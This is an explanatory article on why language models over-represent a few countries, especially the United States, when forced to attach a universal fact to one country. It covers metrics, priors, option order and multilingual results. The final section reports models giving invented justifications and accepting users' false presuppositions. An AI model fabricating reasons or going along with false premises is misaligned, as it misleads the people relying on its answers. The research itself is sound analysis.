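# Cultural over-representation in language models: why commonsense answers concentrate on a few countries

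## Common sense, culture and how a language model learns both

Cultural over-representation in language models is their tendency to answer with a few countries far more often than the question justifies. Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*. One prompt told the model that plants need potassium to grow strong, then asked it to choose the one country where this was most likely to be true from Iran, China, the United States, India and Kenya. Plants need potassium everywhere, so no country on the list is a better answer than another. Over many such statements, the models picked the United States most often.

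### General and cultural commonsense

General commonsense is everyday knowledge that holds everywhere, such as that water freezes when cooled and that lemons are sour. Cultural commonsense is what people within one culture take for granted and people elsewhere may not. According to Shen and colleagues, red wedding dresses are usual in China, India and Vietnam but not in Italy or France, and visitors are expected to bring a gift in Romania, Japan and Russia but not in the United States or Finland.

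A cultural statement is true of some countries and not others. If the question is where brides usually wear red, "China" is correct and "Italy" is a mistake. A universal statement is equally true in all five countries, so no single reply to the potassium question can count as an error. A preference for one country shows up only over hundreds of statements, when answers that should be spread out concentrate on it. Prediction skew is this uneven spread of answers over countries when the question gives no reason to prefer any.

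Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs as Cultural Archives* that common sense rests on cultural experience, not universal logic, so what seems self-evident in one community can mislead in another. This challenges a neat division between the two kinds of common sense. The argument is persuasive for statements about conduct, since thanking the giver of a gift may look universal, but when and how people do it varies a good deal. It gives very little reason to doubt that facts about potassium or freezing water are universal, so a skew in answers about the physical world is cleaner evidence than a skew in answers about conduct.

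### How developers train a model

Developers train a model in stages, and a skew could enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, this is where the model acquires its broad factual knowledge. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete, so it might respond to the potassium question with more questions of the same sort. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good responses to a much smaller set of example prompts. Preference training usually follows, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, where, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, it is hard to write down one correct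 response. People compare pairs of responses, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which one they would prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. (Some methods skip the reward model and learn from the comparisons directly.) An instruction-tuned model has been through supervised fine-tuning and, in most cases, some preference training as well. If a base model already favours the United States, the skew probably comes from the pretraining text. If the skew appears only later, it more likely comes from the fine-tuning examples or the preference comparisons.

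### Three kinds of over-representation

Researchers and journalists often run together three things that call for different tests.

A model may simply have poorer knowledge of some countries. Researchers can test this by naming the country and asking a question with a known answer. When Shen and colleagues did this, they found models generally weaker on everyday questions about Iran and Kenya than on the same questions about the United States, China or India.

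A model may also assume a default country when the question names none. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the national emergency phone number?" in 12 languages. When asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model gave the date of the American one. Such errors need not come from a lack of knowledge, since a model can have learned that Spain's emergency number is 112 and still answer 911 to a question in Spanish.

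A model can also assume a country without naming it in the reply. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), adding one sentence that placed the user in the United States raised the share of replies recommending the emergency room from 20% to 96.7% in Chinese and from 0% to 73.3% in Hindi, but only from 30% to 40% in English. The study interprets the small change in English as a sign that an American setting was already assumed for English questions. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, since there were 30 replies per condition and the English increase amounts to three replies. The explanation also doesn't fit all the results. If location alone explained the differences between languages, the other languages should have risen to about the English level, but four of the five rose far above it.

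Attaching a universal fact to one country is odder than either of these problems, because the answer doesn't depend on a country. The right emergency number depends on where the person asking is, so a useful reply has to assume a place or ask for one. Plants need potassium everywhere. The remedies also differ. More text about Kenya might close a gap in knowledge, and a model that asked "Which country are you in?" would avoid many bad defaults, but neither would obviously stop a model from choosing the United States for the fact about potassium. All three problems may have one cause, such as the amount of American text online, but evidence for one of them is not yet evidence for the others.

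### Measures of skew

The simplest measure is the ratio between two countries' shares. Shen and colleagues pooled the results from all their models and found that the United States came up 6.8 times as often as Kenya. This ratio is easy to understand, but it ignores every other country and can change sharply when the smaller share is tiny. If Kenya's share goes from 2% to 4%, the ratio roughly halves, though only two answers in a hundred have changed.

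A better-behaved approach compares the share a country gets with the share it ought to get. Mor-Lan and colleagues divide one by the other, a quantity they call lift:

$$\text{lift}(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}$$

A value above 1 means that country *c* appears too often. For the United States in particular they subtract instead, which gives the US bias score:

$$B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}}(A_{US}) - P_{\text{exp}}(A_{US})$$

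Here $A_{US}$ is the correct answer for the United States. The second term accounts for American answers that are also correct elsewhere by coincidence, as with a shared drinking age. A locale is a country paired with a language spoken there, such as Spanish in Mexico. If the American answer is correct for a quarter of the locales in question and a model gives it half the time, the score is 0.25. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) invert the fraction and count a country as erased when its expected share is more than three times its observed share. A high number therefore indicates too little attention to a country in their paper and too much in the other.

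Normalised entropy describes the whole spread in one figure. With $p_i$ as the share of answers that go to country *i* and *n* as the number of countries,

$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

where a country with no answers adds nothing to the sum. The result is 0 when every answer names the same country and 1 when all countries get equal shares. If five countries receive 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the answers, it is 0.72.

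The choice of *n* strongly affects the figure, which drops to 0.25 if the model could name any of 100 countries and gave exactly those answers. This is one reason to report the number of countries named alongside the entropy, as Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) do in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* Small samples cause a different problem. Seven answers cannot divide equally among five countries, so they can reach only 0.96. *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) accounts for this by calculating the most even spread that a given number of answers allows.

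### Rival standards of fairness

Researchers have to choose an expected share. Using entropy also involves this choice, though less visibly, because entropy is highest when all shares are equal. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to show that a system has erased anything without some idea, stated or not, of what a better output would be, and they want researchers to state theirs. For a question about a universal fact, there are at least four ways to set the expected share.

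Most tests like the potassium one use equal shares for each country as their standard. Another standard is shares by population, where a country with ten times the people would get ten times the answers. A model might instead answer with the asker's own country, or decline to choose and reply "everywhere". The last three have rough counterparts in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which distinguishes models that give all reasonable answers, models that users can steer towards a particular perspective, and models whose answers match the distribution in some population. Equal shares by country doesn't fit naturally into that scheme, because no actual population is split that way.

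The table shows two of the measures for four sets of answers. The second row uses approximate present-day populations, and the numbers in the other rows are invented.

| Answers (%) | China | India | Iran | Kenya | US | Largest share over smallest | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Shares by population | 42 | 43 | 3 | 2 | 10 | over 20 | 0.71 |
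| Mostly the US | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 12 | 0.72 |
| Own country, all askers Kenyan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 |

A model that answered in proportion to population would have a worse ratio than the one that mostly answers "the United States", and almost the same entropy. A reader given only these two numbers could not tell which model was which. The Kenyan row has the lowest possible entropy and is perfect by the own-country standard.

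Published studies disagree in this way. Mor-Lan and colleagues do not weight countries by population, so they count it as bias when Spanish questions draw answers valid for Mexico more often than answers valid for Honduras. Schwöbel and colleagues measure against population, so they would expect Mexico to lead. In their example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The model is off by a factor of nine if the two sentences should be equally likely, but by nearly 36 if their probabilities should match the numbers of English speakers. The studies also disagree about language. Mor-Lan and colleagues want a question in Korean to be answered about Korea. For Fernandez de Landa and colleagues, the same answer makes the spread of countries less even, and they analyse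 such answers separately.

The accurate answer to where plants need potassium is "everywhere". The prompt rules that answer out, so the most defensible fallback is to give each country an equal share, because the statement itself favours none of them. English-speaking population is the standard that comes closest to justifying the American answers, since the United States has more English speakers than any other country. But that standard suits a sentence like "I live in", whose speaker probably lives where many English speakers live, and it has no bearing on where plants need potassium.

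The test is still slightly strange, because the potassium prompt is phrased as a factual question but researchers score it for representation. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that whether varied answers are good depends on the purpose, because a factual question should get the same correct answer every time, while fair representation requires a range of answers.

The order of preference changes for questions whose answers depend on place. No single emergency number works everywhere, and most people want the one for their own country. The language of the question is only a weak clue to which country that is. French, for instance, is an official language in 29 countries.

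### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

All of this uses countries to stand in for cultures, mostly for practical reasons. A country's name fits easily into a prompt, survey data are sorted by country, and Shen and colleagues chose their five countries mainly because data for them existed. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) reviewed 57 papers on language technology and culture from 2022 to 2024 and found that 36% used nationality as a stand-in for culture. Of the 57 papers, 28% acknowledged that their stand-in, whether nationality or something else, was too coarse to capture variation within a group.

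AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, show that treating a country as one culture hides the ethnic, religious and linguistic differences within it and leaves out diasporas, whose members carry a culture across borders. One test they examined puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treats Arabic as the mark of one "Middle Eastern" culture. Some researchers have begun to work below the national level. Tonga and colleagues use a test of common sense that covers eleven Indonesian provinces separately, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) sorts ten countries into single-culture and multi-culture groups by an index of ethnic division before comparing models with the countries' populations. Using language or region instead of country does not solve the problem either,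 because, as *CultureMINE* (2026) notes, these capture different aspects of culture.

AlKhamissi and colleagues would keep the nation as one layer among several, which seems right. How much error comes from using country as a stand-in for culture depends on the question. Governments set emergency numbers and drinking ages, so the country is usually the correct unit for those, though some rules, like the minimum wage in the United States, vary by state. Country is a much poorer guide to wedding dresses. A universal fact is the same everywhere, so the choice of unit cannot make an answer wrong, but it does affect what a skew means. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that many tests of culture draw on Reddit, X and Wikipedia, which mostly reflect Western, male, urban users. A model trained on similar text that answers "the United States" may be favouring that narrower group, and counting answers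 by country cannot show this.

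## Experiments that make a model choose one country for a universal fact

The potassium question is a forced-choice probe, a test in which the model must pick one country from a fixed list. Shen and colleagues put questions of this form to eight language models. They took the statements from GenericsKB, a public collection of general sentences such as "Dogs bark" (Bhakthavatsalam, Anastasiades and Clark, 2020).

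The statement was "Plants require potassium for vigor and strength" and the question was "In which countries is this statement most likely to be true". The five countries followed in the order Iran, China, the United States, India and Kenya, and the prompt ended with "Select only one country."

Shen and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models from 2023, which far stronger ones have since replaced. Six were free for anyone to download: a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna, which is Llama 2 with different fine-tuning. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers asked the question in English and in machine translations into Chinese, Hindi, Farsi and Swahili.

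### Results in English

The table gives each country's percentage of valid answers when the question was in English. The averages and normalised entropies are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | US | China | India | Iran | Kenya | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22 | 13 | 45 | 19 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 56 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Falcon-7B | 23 | 3 | 3 | 71 | 0 | 0.49 |
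| Falcon-40B | 47 | 37 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2-7B | 37 | 21 | 28 | 11 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2-13B | 58 | 0 | 31 | 2 | 9 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30 | 23 | 8 | 19 | 19 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 59 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Average share | 41.5 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 6.1 | 0.90 |

The United States came first in six of the eight models. Vicuna-7B preferred India and Falcon-7B preferred Iran. For GPT-4, the entropy works out as

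$$H_{\text{norm}} = -\frac{0.59\ln 0.59 + 0.20\ln 0.20 + 0.08\ln 0.08 + 0.01\ln 0.01 + 0.12\ln 0.12}{\ln 5} \approx \frac{1.136}{1.609} \approx 0.71$$

This matches the figure for shares by population, but those shares would give China and India about 85% of the answers, whereas GPT-4 gave them 28%. Falcon-7B, which did not favour the United States, was the most skewed model, with the lowest entropy in the table.

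The average shares match the reported overall ratio of 6.8 between the United States and Kenya, but not Shen and colleagues' claim that the United States came up 2.7 times as often as the runner-up. India was the runner-up, and its average share was 18.6%, against 41.5% for the United States, a ratio of 2.2. The difference could arise if they pooled individual answers instead of averaging across models, which would give more weight to models with more valid answers. But a mistake is at least as likely, because the average share for the United States is 2.7 times that of China, which came fourth.

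Both ratios are averages over models that differed widely. GPT-3.5-turbo picked the United States 1.6 times as often as Kenya, while Falcon-40B picked it about 47 times as often. Averaging also makes the answers look more evenly spread across countries than they were. Most models favored the United States but differed in which other countries they favored, so the averaged shares have an entropy of 0.90, compared with about 0.74 for the typical model.

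Chance can't explain much of this skew, because GPT-4's 59% would have a standard error of about two percentage points even with only 500 valid answers. Shen and colleagues attribute the skew to the training corpus, in which some countries appear much more than others. They may be right, but they did not measure any training text, and the results only partly fit this explanation. GPT-4 chose Kenya more often than India, although English-language text about India must be far more plentiful.

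### Why the answers show a prior

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows what a question with no right answer can measure. Suppose a model treats the prompt as a puzzle about which country a sentence describes. Let $P(c)$ be the probability of country *c* before the model reads the statement, known as the prior. Let $P(s \mid c)$ be the probability of finding statement *s* in a text about that country. Once the model has read the statement, the probability of country *c* is

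$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{k} P(s \mid k)\,P(k)}$$

where the sum runs over the five countries on the list. If the statement is equally likely in every country, then $P(s \mid k)$ is the same number *q* each time, and it cancels:

$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{q\,P(c)}{q\sum_{k} P(k)} = P(c)$$

The last step works because the five priors add up to 1. The statement doesn't change any country's probability, so the answer reflects only how probable each country already was.

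The same rule for a pair of countries separates the two influences:

$$\frac{P(\text{US} \mid s)}{P(\text{Kenya} \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid \text{US})}{P(s \mid \text{Kenya})} \times \frac{P(\text{US})}{P(\text{Kenya})}$$

For GPT-4, the left side is 59 divided by 12, or about 4.9. If the statement were about a local custom, the first fraction on the right could be very large or very small, and the answer would reflect both the model's knowledge and its prior. For a universal fact, that fraction should be 1, so the entire 4.9 would come from the prior.

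Each country's share of the answers matches the prior only if the model gives answers in proportion to their probabilities. Developers can change those proportions with a setting called temperature. A low temperature makes a model give its most probable answer more often than the prior would predict, and a temperature of 0.5 squares every ratio between two countries. A prior that favoured the United States over Kenya by 2.2 to 1 would then produce a ratio of about 4.9 in the answers. Shen and colleagues left each model at its default settings, so differences in skew between models may partly reflect different settings.

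The wording of the question causes more trouble. The printed prompt asks in which of the five countries the statement is most likely to be *true*, so strictly speaking the prior should not affect the answer. Potassium is good for plants in all five, so the countries tie, and anything that favors one of them may decide the answer. A summary of the experiment that Shen and colleagues published in July 2024 words the question differently: "The previous sentence describes things that happen in which one of the following countries?" That version is much closer to the puzzle in the derivation, since someone guessing where an event took place can reasonably consider how often each country comes up.

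### Whether the statements are neutral

The derivation holds only if each statement is equally likely in every country. This could mean that the statement is equally true in each country or that people write it equally often about each country, and the evidence for these two claims differs.

The models judged statements true at fairly similar rates across countries. In a companion task, Shen and colleagues took 1,000 statements from GenericsKB and asked the models whether each was true or false in a named country. GPT-4 accepted 87% or 88% of them for every country, but when it had to choose one country, it chose the United States 59% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted more statements for Iran (72%) than for the United States (63%) but still chose the United States more often. The Llama 2 models were an exception. The smaller one accepted 43% of the statements for the United States and between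 26% and 32% for the other countries. That difference is still too small to explain its choices, because it accepted statements for the United States 1.4 times as often as for Kenya but chose the United States 12 times as often.

According to Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues, about 3.1 million of the 3.4 million sentences in GenericsKB come from a 2001 crawl of .edu websites, most of which belong to American colleges and universities. Shen and colleagues used a higher-quality subset of about a million statements. Roughly three quarters of these come from the main collection, and software generated the rest from databases such as WordNet, a dictionary of how English words relate to one another. The sentence about potassium reads like advice from an American university's gardening pages. If it is, "the United States" is a good guess about where the sentence came from, even though plants need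 potassium in every country.

The first fraction on the right of the formula may be above 1, so GPT-4's ratio of 4.9 could come from a strong prior and neutral statements, an even prior and statements almost five times as common in American text, or a mixture of the two. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some statements are also more closely associated with other countries. "Tigers are striped", an example from *GenericsKB*, is true of tigers in any Kenyan zoo, but people write about tigers in connection with India far more often than with Kenya, so a model that chooses India for that sentence is drawing on relevant knowledge.

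A few of the statements are probably not universal. Two annotators checked 100 sentences from the subset and judged 85% of them to be useful general truths. Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues list "All results are confidential" as an example of a bad sentence that sometimes gets through the filters. Flaws like this can't explain much of the skew. If 15% of the statements were unsuitable and GPT-4 had named the United States for all of them, it would still have named the United States for 52% of the rest.

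Researchers could test how much the source of the sentences matters by writing the same kinds of facts in the style of Kenyan or Indian textbooks, or by separating statements that mention regional plants and animals from those that do not. A skew that stayed the same across the groups would be much better evidence of a prior.

### The order of the countries

Falcon-7B chose Iran for 71% of the statements. Iran comes first in the printed list, so this probably reflects a tendency to pick the first option more than an association between Iran and everyday facts. Little else in the results suggests such an association. When Shen and colleagues tested the model on local customs, it did worse on Iran than on any of the other four countries.

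Shen and colleagues checked the effect of option order, but only for true-or-false questions with the two GPT models. Rewording the prompt, changing the answer words and switching the order of the options altered the results by 0.05 on average. They report no such check for the list of countries, and none for the six downloadable models. Their 2024 summary lists the countries alphabetically, so they may have used more than one order, but they don't give separate results for each order.

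A preference for the first option cannot explain the American lead. The United States came third in the printed prompt, so such a preference would have lowered its share, and GPT-4 and Llama 2-13B almost never chose Iran, which came first. Kenya's low share is harder to interpret, because Kenya came last and some models may neglect the end of a list. Leaving out Falcon-7B lowers Iran's average share from 18.0% to 10.4%, but the ratio of the United States' share to Kenya's falls only from 6.8 to 6.3.

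Newer models are still sensitive to the order of options. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) rotated the options in multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model's answer changed under at least one rotation. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects, the answer changed on 20% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On grade-school science questions, which were easier for the models, the answer changed on 6% to 30% of questions. Order may well matter more when a model must choose one country for a universal fact, because no one country is the correct answer.

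Even when individual answers change with the order of the options, the totals may not. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its MMLU answers changed with the order about as often as before (53%), but its accuracy no longer depended much on the position of the right answer, because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Shen and colleagues report totals, so their results could be sound even if many of the individual answers were arbitrary. Rotating the list so that each country appears once in each position would test this, but it would take five prompts per statement instead of one.

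### Answers that did not count

Shen and colleagues write that a good model would either name all the countries or choose each about equally often, but their scoring measured only the second behaviour. Some models identified a statement as universal and wrote a long explanation instead of choosing a country. The researchers counted these replies as invalid, along with replies that named a country outside the list, and calculated each country's share from the valid answers alone.

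They flag every result for which fewer than half the answers were valid, and none of the English results is flagged. This limits how much discarding invalid answers could have changed the English results. If half of GPT-4's answers were invalid, the United States would account for about 30% of all its answers instead of 59%. The ratio between two countries would stay the same, because counting the invalid answers would lower both shares by the same proportion.

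Discarding these replies may still distort the comparison. If a model replies "everywhere" to the most obviously universal statements, only its answers to statements with some regional association remain, and these will look more skewed. Shen and colleagues say that the long explanations came from the models with more alignment training, which shapes how a model responds to users, so the rule removed more of the best answers from some models than from others.

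A better design would offer "everywhere" as an option and count how often models choose it. Models differ a lot in how often they use such an option. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asks models to judge between pairs of countries, and in one condition, four models comparing Britain and the United States called the two equal in anywhere from 0% to 82% of cases. An "everywhere" option would make the test much easier, and a capable model might choose it every time. The forced version would then still show which country the model favours when it has to pick one, but it would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

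### Asking in other languages

Asking the question in a country's own language raised that country's share of the answers in 27 of 32 cases (eight models and four languages). The share rose in 24 of the 27 cases in which at least half the answers were valid. GPT-4 chose China for 20% of the statements in English and 73% in Chinese. India's share rose from 8% to 37% in Hindi, Kenya's from 12% to 41% in Swahili, and Iran's from 1% to 16% in Farsi. Shen and colleagues suggest that the language itself carries a prior, which fits the derivation above, since a question in Swahili raises Kenya's prior probability whatever the statement is.

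The models chose Kenya more often when asked in Swahili, but they answered questions about Kenyan customs less accurately in Swahili than in English. Shen and colleagues gave them 125 fill-in-the-blank questions about each country, such as which side of a car the driver sits on in China. Random guessing would get about a quarter of them right. In English, GPT-4 got between 81% and 85% right for the United States, China and India, but 53% for Kenya and 44% for Iran. In Swahili, its score on Kenya fell to 45%. GPT-3.5-turbo's score on Kenya fell further, from 57% to 38%, even though it chose Kenya for universal statements almost three times as often in Swahili as in English.

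That makes another result harder to interpret. In the last companion task, the models had to fill in a missing country or nationality in 700 sentences about local culture, such as one about who celebrates Nowruz, the Persian new year. Both GPT models did better on sentences about Iran in Farsi and on sentences about Kenya in Swahili. GPT-3.5-turbo, for example, went from 53% to 76% on the sentences about Iran. The models may have better access to knowledge about Iran in Farsi, but a model that just answers "Iran" more often in Farsi would also score higher. The researchers tested only the Iranian sentences in Farsi, so the result fits either explanation. Testing sentences about India or Kenya in Farsi would show whether the models also wrongly answer "Iran" more often.

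Results from the missing-country task also suggest that models do not always default to the United States. One sentence described people who spend a lot of money on clothes every year, and the expected answer was "Americans", though it could apply almost anywhere. A model that chose the United States whenever it was unsure would do well on sentences like this. In English, however, the eight models restored the right answer in only 35% to 70% of the American sentences. All but one did better on the Indian sentences, although many of those were easier because they named things such as Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine.

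### Objections to forced choice

Much of the criticism of forced-choice testing comes from research on opinions and values, where questions also often have no correct answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) changed superficial features of survey questions, such as whether the scale started or ended with "very important". These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers differ between countries. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) similarly argues that multiple-choice answers are too noisy to reveal a model's cultural perspective and may miss one that appears clearly in its ordinary writing.

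Critics disagree about how the format distorts the results. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, in *Break the Checkbox*, found that models matched national cultures more closely when they could answer freely. *GYROval* (2026), a newer test of cultural values, cites this alongside work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that answers to survey questions became close to random once they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Moore and colleagues found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. If the near-random result carried over to the country question, most of the skew would disappear, because each country would get about a fifth of the answers. It may not carry over, because a preference for a country that appears in a great deal of text has a firmer basis than a preference for "agree" over "disagree". No one has settled this for universal facts, which is the strongest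 reason to repeat the experiment with a rotated list.

Other critics object to badly made questions. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber list unanswerable questions among the common faults of multiple-choice tests and recommend methods from educational testing, including scoring that discourages guessing. *BenchMarker* (2026) compared ten models on flawed and sound questions and concluded that errors in writing the questions are the most important faults to fix. By these standards the potassium question is very poor, because it has five correct options and tells the model to choose one, so the model can only guess.

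These critics mostly want to measure what a model knows, and a question with five equally good answers is useless for that. Shen and colleagues chose such a question deliberately, though, because they wanted to see which countries a model favors when it has to guess. The criticism is stronger when the test is used to draw conclusions about ordinary use. Very few people ask a chatbot which one of five countries has plants that need potassium, and a preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose may never affect users.

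*To Generate or Discriminate?*, by Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, points out that open-ended answers also depend on the prompt and on settings such as temperature, and that producing an answer is harder than choosing one because there are many more possibilities. A poor result may therefore come from the task and not from bias. However, an open question could reveal a preference for a country that a fixed list leaves out. If a model's favourite were Japan, for example, the five-country test would miss it.

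### Later experiments

Later studies that cite an American bias have often measured something else. *Does Mapo Tofu Contain Coffee?* (Zhou, Karidi and colleagues, 2025) introduced FmLAMA, a test in which researchers typically give a model the name of a dish and have it complete a sentence about the ingredients. They score the model from 0 to 100 by how high it ranks the dish's listed ingredients. They tested models including Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and several older kinds, such as Google's BERT (2018), on an English version with 1,549 dishes from 14 countries.

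Zhou and colleagues report a pronounced bias towards American food, but their averages are less clear-cut. American dishes score 22.0, Indian dishes 22.2 and Iranian dishes 20.9, against 16.7 for all dishes and 7.4 for Russian ones. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, the most capable of the models, Iran comes first, narrowly ahead of India in Llama 2 and by more in the other two. That lead is not very reliable, because the dataset has only 21 Iranian dishes. When people familiar with each cuisine graded Llama 3's answers, the United States scored 70 and Britain 72.

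Because some dishes are also easier than others, Zhou and colleagues scored a crude strategy that always names the ten most common ingredients. It did better on Italian food (18.1) than on American food (11.1), which suggests that the American dishes are not simply easy. Dividing the models' average by this strategy's score gives a rough measure of how much they know beyond the obvious. The result is about the same for the United States (2.0), India (1.9) and China (2.1). English names may also help, since "clam chowder" reveals an ingredient and many foreign names do not.

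FmLAMA tests knowledge of local food and does not ask the model to choose a country, but its results show something about how models use a country once they have inferred one. Pasta made up 47% of Llama 3's wrong answers about Italian dishes, and butter made up 45% of its wrong answers about French dishes. The model had apparently recognised where the dish came from and then guessed a stereotypical ingredient.

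Other recent tests also name the country or ask about local knowledge. Binegde and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring cultural commonsense in multilingual large language models*, compared 15 models on everyday questions about 16 countries and found a gap of 64.2% between cultures with plentiful data and those with little. This confirms that gaps like those found with the earlier questions about local customs are not limited to the five countries covered in 2024. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared test for research teams, names a country and offers four answers, each from a different country or region. Its organisers removed questions with more than one correct answer, which would have excluded the potassium question. But because each wrong option comes from another place, mistakes could still show which country a model defaults to. If models asked about Kenya chose the American option more often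 than the other wrong ones, that would be evidence of the same skew, even in a test where each question has one correct answer.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of the country-choice experiment on current models. Any claim that today's models pick the United States 6.8 times as often as Kenya for universal facts rests on results from 2023 models.

The closest recent evidence comes from *The Culture Within* (2026), which examined models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families without giving them a list or a statement to judge. It recorded each model's internal state, the set of numbers the model computes just before it starts to answer, first with no country in the prompt and then with one of 75 countries named. Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, which suggests that they default to something close to a US setting when no country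 is named. The more naming a country changed the state, the more it improved the model's answers about local norms, with correlations of 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen.

This method avoids the American source of the sentences, the order of the options and the discarded replies, and it still finds a prior that favours the United States. But the other English-speaking countries also changed the state less than most countries did, so some of that prior may favour the English-speaking world in general. The study also concerns social norms, and a model needs to assume some country to answer questions about them. Rerunning the older experiment would test whether the same assumption affects the model's answers about potassium.

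## The reasons models give for choosing a country

Some models in the country-choice experiment gave reasons for their answers. Shen and colleagues write that the wrong association between a universal fact and a country "often comes together with hallucinated explanations", or invented reasons. They scored only the country and do not report how often models invented reasons. The clearest evidence they print is two short replies from unnamed models.

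The first question was where it is true that some enzymes break down food, and the reply was that the United States has many foods rich in enzymes. The second was whether ice is less dense than water in China, and the reply was that this is false because ice in China is denser than water. Only the first reply involves choosing a country, since the second question already names one.

The claim about ice is invented and easy to refute. The claim about enzymes is more or less true, since raw pineapple and papaya contain them, but it is just as true of India or Kenya. It also doesn't address the statement, which was about enzymes breaking down food, not about food containing enzymes. A reason supports choosing the United States over Kenya only if it makes the statement more likely to hold in the United States than in Kenya. Checking the facts would expose the reply about ice but not the one about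 enzymes. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, similarly separates fabricated justifications from plausible arguments that stress the points in favour and play down the rest.

An invented reason does not by itself show that a model favours a country. In the true-or-false task, Vicuna-13B did not accept that most parakeets have a metabolism, saying that it depends on the species. It accepted 69% of statements for the United States and between 71% and 74% for the other four countries, so a preference for the United States does little to explain its answer about parakeets.

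### How a choice can produce its own reason

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. An instruction to select one country encourages a reply that starts with the country's name. For a question *q*, the probability of a reply that names country *c* and then gives reason *r* is

$$P(c, r \mid q) = P(c \mid q)\,P(r \mid q, c)$$

The first factor is the probability of the country's name, which doesn't depend on the written reason. For a fact that is true everywhere, it is just the model's prior. The second factor is the probability of the reason given that name. In most text, an explanation that follows a claim supports it, so a model trained on that text will probably give a reason in favour of the country it has named. The order of the words doesn't prove that the reason came second, because the model could have computed it internally before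 writing the name. But a fact that holds in every country gives no good reason to choose one over another.

Suppose someone asks in which of the five countries water is most likely to freeze when cooled, and why. The wording implies that the answer differs between countries. A model whose prior favours the United States names it and then has to give a reason. It might write that northern states have long winters in which lakes freeze over. That is true, but parts of China and Iran have such winters too, and the question is about what happens to water once it is cold, not how often the weather makes it cold. The model might instead invent a difference, such as American water freezing at a higher temperature than Kenyan water.

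A good reply would reject the question's premise and point out that water freezes when cooled in all five countries. If the user insists on one country, the model can name one and add that the choice is arbitrary.

Researchers could test this account by writing the start of a model's reply themselves. If the model continues "Kenya, because" as smoothly as "the United States, because", its reasons are poor evidence of why it usually picks the United States. No one appears to have published such a test for universal facts.

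### Questions with false presuppositions

Models often go along with questions that assume something false. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025), a GPT model rejected 84% of false presuppositions, while a Llama model accepted 50% and a Mistral model accepted 92%. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that accept a user's mistaken premise even though they have the correct knowledge, and then produce a plausible rationale for doing so.

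Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer, do only slightly better. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) took about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge and made five queries from each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Turning reasoning on, or up, in six models raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning versions still left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article.

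Reasoning also made the models more likely to take a side. On partly true claims, where the right response was neutral, accuracy fell from 26% to 8% in GPT-OSS 20B and from 19% to 5% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Accuracy rose slightly in two Qwen models, but only to 9% and 7%. This is a bad sign for the country question, where the right response is also not to take a side.

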